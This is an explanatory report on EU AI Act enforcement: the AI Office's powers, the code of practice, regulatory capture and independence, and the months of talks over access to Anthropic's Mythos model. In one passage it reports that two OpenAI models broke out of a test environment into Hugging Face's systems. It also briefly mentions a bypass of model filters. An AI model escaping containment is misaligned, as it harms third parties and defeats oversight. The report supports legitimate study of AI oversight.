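# Whether a European regulator may trade enforcement for access to AI models, and how independent AI oversight bodies must be

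## The regulator, the developers and the bargain in question

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it covers the mostly American companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises those companies through the AI Office, which is part of its own staff. The office needs to test a model to judge how dangerous it is, and the company that built the model controls the means of testing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access and fine a company that refuses. Before that date it could only ask, and it may still have to ask for some kinds of access. When a regulator has to ask, the obvious thing it can offer in return is restraint in using its own powers.

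### Who supervises whom

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office does that work but has no separate legal existence. Under Article 3(47) of the Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. *Article 92*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an annotated copy of the law, quotes this provision. The office has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026,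 according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

The Act calls a company under this supervision a "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever its headquarters are. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for a model that produces language, or images or video from text, and whose training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). At 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times that amount, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel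 of independent experts. A provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

Those duties are to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse. According to The Next Web's summary, the Commission's guidance lists four systemic risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

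Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission says its staff spent the year before enforcement began receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute points out that refusing access to a model is itself a ground for a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

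### What access can mean

A company can truthfully say that it has given a regulator "access" when it has handed over very little. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission is to run its evaluations, lists several kinds, and they differ a great deal in what a tester can learn from them:

- An application programming interface, or API, lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. A tester who has only this sees roughly what a paying customer sees, with all the company's filters and refusals in place.
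- Access without safeguards removes those filters. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and anyone who gets round the refusal, or steals the model, has that ability. The regulation does not list this kind by name. It does forbid "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which seems broad enough to cover filters when the purpose of the test is to measure what the model can do.
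- Source code is the set of programs that train and run the model.
- Weights are the numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. Whoever holds them can run it on other machines, retrain it and study how it works inside. They are also what a thief would most like to have, so a regulator that asks for them takes on a serious duty to guard them.
- Access to infrastructure covers the machines that host the model, where a tester can check whether the company's security is as good as its documents claim.

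The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while it is answering. It can request access to anything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission does with the model. A company that can watch the tests can work out what the regulator is looking for and prepare for it.

The purpose of access matters as much as its depth. Evaluation access lets a public body test a model's risks and its provider's compliance. Defensive access lets the recipient use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker finds them. Anthropic's Mythos made defensive access valuable because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted partners, partly to give defenders time to adapt. A hospital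 or bank using the model for defence needs it to work reliably on its own code. It doesn't need to know how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, so it may lose little by agreeing to the company's terms. An evaluator that accepts the company's terms on what to test or publish defeats much of the purpose of testing.

The Commission can demand access for only one of these purposes. Article 92 lets it do so to check compliance, where the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The article does not entitle the Commission, or a European bank, to use a model for defence. The Commission's power over unreleased models is also less certain, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A trade would therefore be most tempting for defensive access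 and early access, which the company can refuse without breaking an order.

### Three forms the trade could take

The most formal kind of bargain is a commitment decision, which is based on Article 93 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 93*). Before the AI Office orders a provider to do something, it may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". The company avoids a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission gets a promise it can enforce. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen the proceedings if the company breaks its word, if the information behind the closure was misleading, or if the risk changes significantly. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU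 AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the mechanism to EU competition law, where companies have long ended investigations in this way. Article 93 is worded to cover promises to reduce a risk, however, so it is doubtful that a promise of access alone could secure such a decision.

A regulator can also announce lighter treatment in advance for any company that meets a stated condition. The Commission has done so for providers that sign its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. For the first year, it promised to treat a signatory that fell short of the code as acting in good faith. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, it also promises signatories "increased trust", and Christoph adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information. An arrangement like this is open to every provider, and anyone can read its terms and object to them. However,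 the regulator gives something up before any particular company has shown that it deserves the trust.

Forbearance can also go unannounced, when a regulator has a power and a reason to use it but lets the matter rest because it wants the company's help with something else. There may be no agreement, only an understanding that a fine would make later meetings harder. Forbearance is normal, since an office with 36 evaluators has to leave most things alone and a warning that works takes less work than a case. But an outsider cannot tell whether the office judged the matter minor, ran out of staff or made a trade. The Commission describes its dialogues with providers as a "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is "not sufficient". That order is sensible, but without some published indication of when a dialogue has failed, it would be very hard to tell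 whether the Commission was being patient or had made a bargain.

### The case for trust, and the risk in it

The argument for enforcing gently is that a regulator may learn more from developers who trust it. Three years before the Commission had any powers under the Act, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and that its own developer may fail to notice them. The paper concluded that regulators need "visibility" into development, through disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. A formal demand is a poor way to find out about things that nobody outside the company has thought to ask about. Engineers who trust the regulator's staff may mention an odd result that worried them last week, but if they receive a legal request with a fine attached, they will probably leave the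 reply to lawyers, who will answer the question as written. The Act leaves room for a less formal approach by allowing the office to hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests access.

Events in 2026 showed how much the Commission depends on what companies tell it. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The new powers did not end the problem. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office but that it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases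 from the press. She said this was because the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their AI agents are doing. If she is right, trust can achieve only so much, because even a willing company cannot share what it has not found out. The regulator would then need companies to monitor their models better, which it can order them to do.

The year of dialogue also did not give the office all the access it wanted. Just before its enforcement powers began, The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Mythos. This is limited evidence against cooperation, because the Commission could not yet impose fines. Dialogue backed by the threat of fines might have worked better, and most people who favour dialogue have that combination in mind. However, it only works while companies believe the threat. Christoph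 worries that if the office keeps deferring to informal engagement, it will lose credibility and providers will decide how much to spend on compliance accordingly. In July, members of the European Parliament, think tanks and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise.

Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that self-regulation would be enough, and thought it would probably need backing from an authority that could identify and punish violations. This view is hardly limited to the industry's critics, since the paper's contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. The disagreement is mostly about how long a regulator should talk with developers before acting, and who gets to see the results of those talks.

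### Capture and independence

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery. Officials who learn most of what they know from the companies may come to see the problem as the companies do, and officials who will soon need a company's help have a reason to avoid a quarrel with it. The US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing is the usual example. Lenience alone does not prove capture, since a regulator may hold back because the public gains more from information than from a fine. What matters is whose interest the restraint serves, but outsiders can rarely observe that, so they have to look at the conditions that make capture likely. This is why they care about a regulator's independence, which means different things depending on where the pressure comes from.

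Independence from firms is the most familiar kind. The Commission's rules show what it means for the outside experts appointed to test models. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract, looking back at least 12 months before the evaluation. An expert must stay independent for the whole appointment, and the Commission can dismiss one who does not. Financial and staff ties are easy to check this way. It is harder to detect, from a declaration of interests, that a tester depends on a company for continued access, although this may influence the tester just as strongly.

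Independence from politics means that ministers, commissioners or foreign governments cannot steer a particular case. The AI Office has little of it by design. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the office within the department for digital policy and under that department's annual plan, and has it help prepare decisions that the Commission itself adopts. Since nearly all the companies in question are foreign, a fine can also become a diplomatic issue. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who follows the law's implementation, told The Next Web that the Act was entering "the geopolitical stage". A respectable argument against such independence is that commissioners answer to an elected parliament, and politicians cannot easily correct a body they cannot direct.

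The kind of independence people most often overlook is independence from the body's own competing tasks. The 2024 decision charges the AI Office with enforcing the Act, but also with supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to Europe's competitiveness. The office has units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance, alongside units for innovation, robotics and AI in health. It has no particular brief to help American providers such as OpenAI grow, but it does have one to get good AI into European companies and hospitals, so a provider can put pressure on it by delaying a model's European release. The pull towards leniency would be more direct with a European developer such as Mistral.

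The question in the cases is what a regulator can offer a company in return for cooperation while remaining able to act against it. That depends on the conditions attached to the access, who can see the bargain, and whether the officials who make it are also responsible for promoting the industry.

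## The Code of Practice: lighter supervision for developers who sign

The most open of these bargains is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The AI Act states providers' duties in general terms, and the code turns them into steps that companies can take and officials can check. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, explains that Article 56 of the Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to adhere to the code. A company that signs agrees to follow the code and report to the AI Office, and the Commission says that in return it will supervise that company differently.

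The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

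### What the Commission promises

The European Commission (2025) made its main promises in guidelines issued a week after the code. For companies that follow the code, the Commission will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to it. In practice, officials first compare a company's conduct with the code, and the company does not have to make its own case that it complies with the law. The Commission also promises these companies "increased trust" on the grounds that they are open about what they do.

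The Commission warns that companies outside the code "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information", and for access to their models, but it does not commit to sending signatories fewer. It expects to ask more of companies outside the code because it will know less about how they comply. They have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. On this reasoning, the extra requests are not a punishment for refusing to sign, although a company may experience them as one.

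The Commission "may" treat a company's commitments under the code as a mitigating factor when setting fines, "depending on the specific circumstances". This has a basis in the Act, which, as quoted in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, refers to commitments "made" in a code of practice. The Commission's guidelines instead refer to commitments "implemented" in line with one. The difference could matter, because under the guidelines' wording a company that signs and then does nothing has no claim to a reduced fine. The guidelines don't specify the size of the reduction.

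The European Commission has described its leniency toward signatories in the first year in two ways. On a questions-and-answers page last updated in July 2026, it says that if signatories did not implement everything at once, the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Elsewhere it says only that the office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments, which leaves the office free to object. The Commission gave up very little, because it had no power to fine any provider during that year, signatory or not, and it announced that it would use fines against any provider still not fully compliant when the year ended. Signatories mainly got an assurance that early shortfalls would not count as bad faith. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, calls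 the arrangement a one-year grace period for signatories, which makes it sound more valuable than it was.

Adhering to the code is also not "conclusive evidence" that a company complies with the law, according to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under the Act, a company gets a presumption of conformity only by following harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write, and the code is a stopgap until those exist.

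### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta was not on the list. When the first signatures came in, TechInformed reported that Meta had called the code too restrictive and that xAI had criticised the parts it rejected as "overreach". No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the September 2026 list.

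TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories at the start, so the list has become shorter. The Commission does not explain why on its page. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but some of the missing companies could instead have merged or closed.

The US government objected to the whole arrangement and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, MLex). On the official wording, a company that refuses can expect more paperwork and perhaps more tests, and it loses a possible discount on a fine. These consequences put some pressure on companies, but they are too light to make the complaint a strong one, and Meta evidently thought it could live with them.

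### What a signatory gives in return

Developers who sign the code give outside testers of their choice access to their models, and they give the AI Office documents. Signing does not give the office itself access to a model.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test it. The signatory can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

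The code is fairly demanding about what testers should receive. Where appropriate, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers). They should also be able to see some of the model's internal calculations. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days suitable for most tests. The company may not store or analyse what testers type in and get back unless the testers agree. The Commission's own evaluation rules also address the concern that a company might watch its examiners.

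After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules protect evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, but the company sets and publishes the criteria for choosing them. The Commission has also said that its enforcement will take into account that outside evaluation is a young field whose methods may be inconsistent.

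The AI Office itself receives documents. A signatory must send it an unredacted copy of its safety framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk, within five business days of confirming the framework. By the time a model goes on the market, the office must also have a model report with test results, the reasons for judging the risk acceptable and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It can ask for more samples. A company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The office can refuse this small concession, unlike the first-year leniency.

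The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes a clause from the code's first draft under which companies would ensure independent testing before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The final chapter keeps the third-party evaluators but drops the AI Office. This may be a concession to industry, or it may be a matter of law, since the office's power to test models comes from the Act and a voluntary code can't enlarge it. Either way, the Commission did not get evaluation access for itself in exchange for lighter supervision.

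Torchio and Goodgeri also criticise the timing. They argue that regulators may discover a dangerous ability too late because the full report is due only when a model goes on sale, and they want interim reports before release. The Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, so it may learn of dangerous abilities earlier, but that depends on how much a company chooses to share.

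### Why leniency needs a penalty behind it

The standard account of when gentle enforcement works is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades, which is how it deals with most companies most of the time. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings and fines, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. When the company complies, the regulator moves back down.

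They argue that many managers want to obey the law, and that a regulator that treats them as suspects wastes their goodwill. They also argue that a company that could gain by cheating will cooperate with a gentle regulator only if it expects the regulator to become stricter when it cheats. The regulator therefore needs severe penalties that it seldom uses, and companies must believe it would use them.

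The Commission's scheme broadly resembles this. It promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", and its powers become more severe in steps. But Ayres and Braithwaite would have a regulator start gently with everyone and then respond to what each company does, whereas the Commission gives signatories extra trust before it has seen how they behave. Signing is easy and reversible, so it is weak evidence of good intentions. It is still some evidence, because signatories commit to outside tests and to handing over documents that would make a breach easier to spot.

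A provider's incentive to cooperate depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. That fine can apply to ignoring a request for information as well as to breaking the rules on safety. Suppose also that not cooperating would save the company €30 million in staff time, testing and delay. If it cares only about money, it will cooperate when the chance of a fine multiplied by the size of the fine is greater than the saving. It would therefore need to think it had more than a 5% chance of paying the full fine (30 divided by 600).

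If the company expects leniency for signing to halve any fine, the break-even chance of a fine doubles to 10%. It may also expect the AI Office to look at it less closely, which would lower the actual chance of a fine. The table assumes that the office fines a company for one in five breaches it discovers.

| Company | Chance that the office discovers the breach | Chance of a fine | Size of fine | Expected fine | Does cooperating pay? |
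|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not signed | 40% | 8% | €600 million | €48 million | Yes |
| Signed; fine halved | 40% | 8% | €300 million | €24 million | No |
| Signed; fine halved and less scrutiny | 20% | 4% | €300 million | €12 million | No |
| Signed; fine halved but reports reveal more | 60% | 12% | €300 million | €36 million | Yes |

The case for the code assumes something like the bottom row, where a signatory faces a smaller fine but tells the office so much that a breach is harder to hide, and the greater risk of being caught outweighs the smaller fine. If the company's reports contain little useful information, it ends up in the third row, where the office has reduced the fine without making a breach much harder to hide.

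Denying the discount to companies that deliberately withhold information would also remove much of the damage in the middle rows. The Commission's use of the word "implemented" suggests such a limit. A discount for honest shortfalls, such as a security measure that arrives three months late, does much less harm to deterrence and still gives companies a reason to sign. But honest shortfalls are hard to distinguish from deliberate withholding, particularly when the company holds most of the evidence.

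In practice, regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the company expected a fine of only €60 million, the break-even chance would be 50%. But a company that gets caught could also lose customers and have to delay its European release. If those losses came to €400 million on top of the maximum fine, the break-even chance would fall to 3%. The office could also deter companies by withdrawing its trust and sending a signatory as many requests as it sends a company that hasn't signed. The guidelines explain what a company loses by opting out of a chapter, but they contain no procedure for withdrawing favourable treatment from a company that signs and then fails to meet its commitments.

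The chance of discovery depends heavily on staff numbers. When the code came out, the experts who had drafted its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A year later, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models was little more than a third of that size.

There is a little evidence of how companies behaved during the year when they could not be fined. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training data summary the Act requires, while some smaller providers had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Since most of the large Western developers had signed the code by then, the remark probably applies to signatories too. Ayres and Braithwaite would predict this of companies that saw no penalty coming, but it's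 one official's impression, and there are other explanations. A large developer facing copyright lawsuits has good reason to be careful about describing its training data. The smaller providers that cooperated faced no fines either, so fear of a fine cannot be the only reason companies cooperate.

### Who shaped the terms

Such a trade also depends on who writes its terms, and critics say the companies had too much influence. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, published a report on the drafting. As Torchio and Goodgeri summarise it, industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. They add that experts in the working groups complained of the Commission's lack of openness from around the third draft, and that significant concessions came in the last few months.

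One example they give is that the final text dropped protection for whistleblowers. This is nearly right, but the safety chapter still mentions not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities, though only as one possible feature of a healthy risk culture. But not every late change favoured the companies. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome the removal of a two-tier list of risks that had made some serious harms, such as large-scale discrimination, look optional. They also think the Commission "for the most part, skilfully managed" the process.

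The Commission defends the process mostly by citing how many people took part. It counts more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, with 13 independent experts in charge of the text. The drafters of the safety chapter say they used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had to deal with "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". Neither statement responds directly to the complaint, because a process can be open to 1,400 people and still give a few of them better access to the officials who matter. Commissioner Virkkunen did not help the Commission's case when she recommended the code to companies. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version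 of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Involving the companies closely has some merit, since they know how the models work and a voluntary code is useless if none of them will sign it. Industry probably didn't simply get its way, since Meta refused to sign the code and xAI rejected two of its three chapters, though a company can successfully lobby to weaken a text and still dislike what remains. Without a record of who asked for which change, outsiders can't tell how much of the final wording came from the companies.

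The wording matters because the code can affect the duty itself as well as how strictly the Commission enforces it. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, a member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used in developing their models, while the code seemed to make an exception. The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asked the Commission to clarify. If the complaint is correct, a company could follow the code and still violate the Act, and the Commission would have to choose between enforcing the Act and keeping its promise to judge signatories by the code.

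Ayres and Braithwaite worried about capture too. They proposed that public-interest groups should see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with companies and be able to bring cases themselves. Such groups could at least comment on each draft of the code. Now that the code is in force, its signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to work out how to apply it consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules and list of members.

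## Anthropic's Mythos model and five months of asking for access

Anthropic had already signed the whole code of practice when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its signature gave the Commission no right to try the model. The Commission spent the next five months asking for access on behalf of a European body, and got some in September. The talks were an obvious opportunity to trade leniency for access, because the Commission badly wanted access and for most of that time had no power to compel it.

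### A restricted release

Anthropic did not put Mythos on sale because the model can exploit the software flaws it finds. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave a preview to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their own systems. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counts 12 American technology companies in the inner circle, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and 40 others that Anthropic did not name. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

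Europe's authorities had almost no part in this. Politico, as summarised by The Decoder, spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model works but no chance to test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment on whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the code but did not answer when asked whether they had discussed Mythos. By then the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested the model and published its findings.

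Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who worked on drafting the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market. If it had, the Act's duties would have applied. The Commission could argue that they applied anyway, since its guidelines treat even a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential to a product or service in the EU. The Commission said it was looking into what EU law implied, but even a clear answer in its favour would have changed little before August.

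### Pressure in May, and a rival's offer

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen asking that ENISA get access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states also wanted access. The Next Web reported that they had learned Mythos had found weaknesses in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but that no European institution could see the findings.

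The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, and the company declined, citing short notice. It later sent a representative, though not the head of public policy whom the committee had asked for. IAPP reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the May hearing that the office had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She reminded the committee that the company would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August. She also hoped that Anthropic, as a signatory of the code, would keep to its commitments if it released Mythos to the public. On 11 May Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission had so far held "four or five meetings"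 with the company, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

OpenAI made its own offer that same week, when George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission proposing access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Schaefer identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and describes a plan to share it with the AI Office, European businesses and governments, and to provide security briefings from OpenAI's engineers.

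Osborne argued that AI companies shouldn't be the only judges of cyber safety. There is no public sign that OpenAI asked for anything in return for its offer, but it stood to gain anyway. The offer made its main rival look unhelpful, and OpenAI was already contacting member states about a model that their utilities and ministries might later pay for. Regnier publicly welcomed "the engagement of OpenAI" while noting that the talks with Anthropic were "at different stages". A regulator's praise for volunteering is valuable to a company, though the regulator can still open a case against that company later.

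### An invitation, then an American order

Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), although Digital Watch dates the meeting to 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) noted that no EU agency had received the model before.

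An ENISA official said that the agency still had no active access to the model. Digital Watch explained that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who said that the priority was to agree terms and build a framework for "secure access". Foo (2026), in *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, reports that the Commission's Regnier spoke on 1 June only of "potential future access".

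On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one new model. Fable 5, for general use, had filters that blocked dangerous requests, and Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had some of those filters removed. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

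The order had no stated connection with Europe's request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. Researchers at Amazon had found it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which argues that weaker models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. ENISA's staff could not have used Mythos 5 during those weeks even if the terms had been ready.

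The restrictions eased in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June the government lifted its controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA had not yet led to "effective access" and promised to intensify its talks with Anthropic (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

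On 10 September, 39 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began and more than three months after the invitation, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither did UK AISI, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic was probably not singling out the EU.

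### Who should decide who may look

Anthropic's published reasons for holding Mythos back apply to everyone. The model helps attackers as much as defenders, and the company wrote in June that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Every new Glasswing partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. This seems reasonable for a model that would be valuable to steal, but it doesn't explain why a British institute got early access and the AI Office did not.

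Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers while limiting bureaucracy and the risk of leaks, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" to it. The Decoder similarly blamed Europe's lack of a public body that could work with developers on the same technical level. A company might sensibly prefer testers it already knows, but choosing who may examine a dangerous product this way favours whoever started first, because a new regulator can hardly build a record of testing advanced models without access to any.

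The US government also constrained Anthropic. In mid-May the White House opposed any wider release of Mythos, and Anthropic said it had expanded Glasswing after several weeks of working with the US government, among others. The June order clearly constrained the company from then on. It's less clear how much Washington constrained it in April and May, when no public order barred foreigners and British officials had already tested the model.

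The Commission mainly answered that the AI Office's powers would start in August. Regnier said the Commission would then make sure that it received access to Mythos "if needed". Pisonero Hernández also reported him saying that Mythos was "not one off" and that more such models were coming. Some officials at the May hearing doubted that one model deserved so much attention. Despina Spanou, who works on cybersecurity at the Commission, urged lawmakers not to neglect basic protections that Europe could already require by law. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using weaker models to repair their systems.

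They have a point about the urgency. Glasswing partners' repairs to widely used software protect Europeans too, and Foo reported in June that fears about Mythos as an attacker's tool "now seem overstated". But those repairs don't fix flaws in software that a European bank writes for itself, and a regulator cannot judge whether fears are overstated if it has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do.

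Critics objected less to Anthropic's caution than to Anthropic making the decision. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had advised the Commission on the code, told Politico they were concerned that private companies had control over such decisions. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, complained that ENISA had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" for a place. The article argued that Europe is merely queuing if it has to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure.

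Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, worried more about the US government. She told Schaefer that Europe could not claim autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". The AI Act addresses the first complaint much more than hers. The Commission can now order a company to open a model for evaluation, but it cannot lift an American export control. If it issued an order while such a control was in force, the company could not obey both governments. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself, which might have met Law's point about its lack of a record but would not have helped during the American shutdown.

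### What ENISA received

Anthropic and the Commission argued for months over the "type and scope" of ENISA's access, according to Business Standard. Neither has publicly explained the details of the disagreement. ENISA might want the model with its remaining filters off, and Anthropic might want them on. They would also have to settle which staff could use it, on what machines, whose software those staff could examine, and whether ENISA could share its findings with national agencies or the AI Office.

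Only a few of these questions now have answers. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web reports that neither side has disclosed which configuration the agency is testing. The Commission is also drawing up general rules for access to advanced models, which the next agreement may be able to build on.

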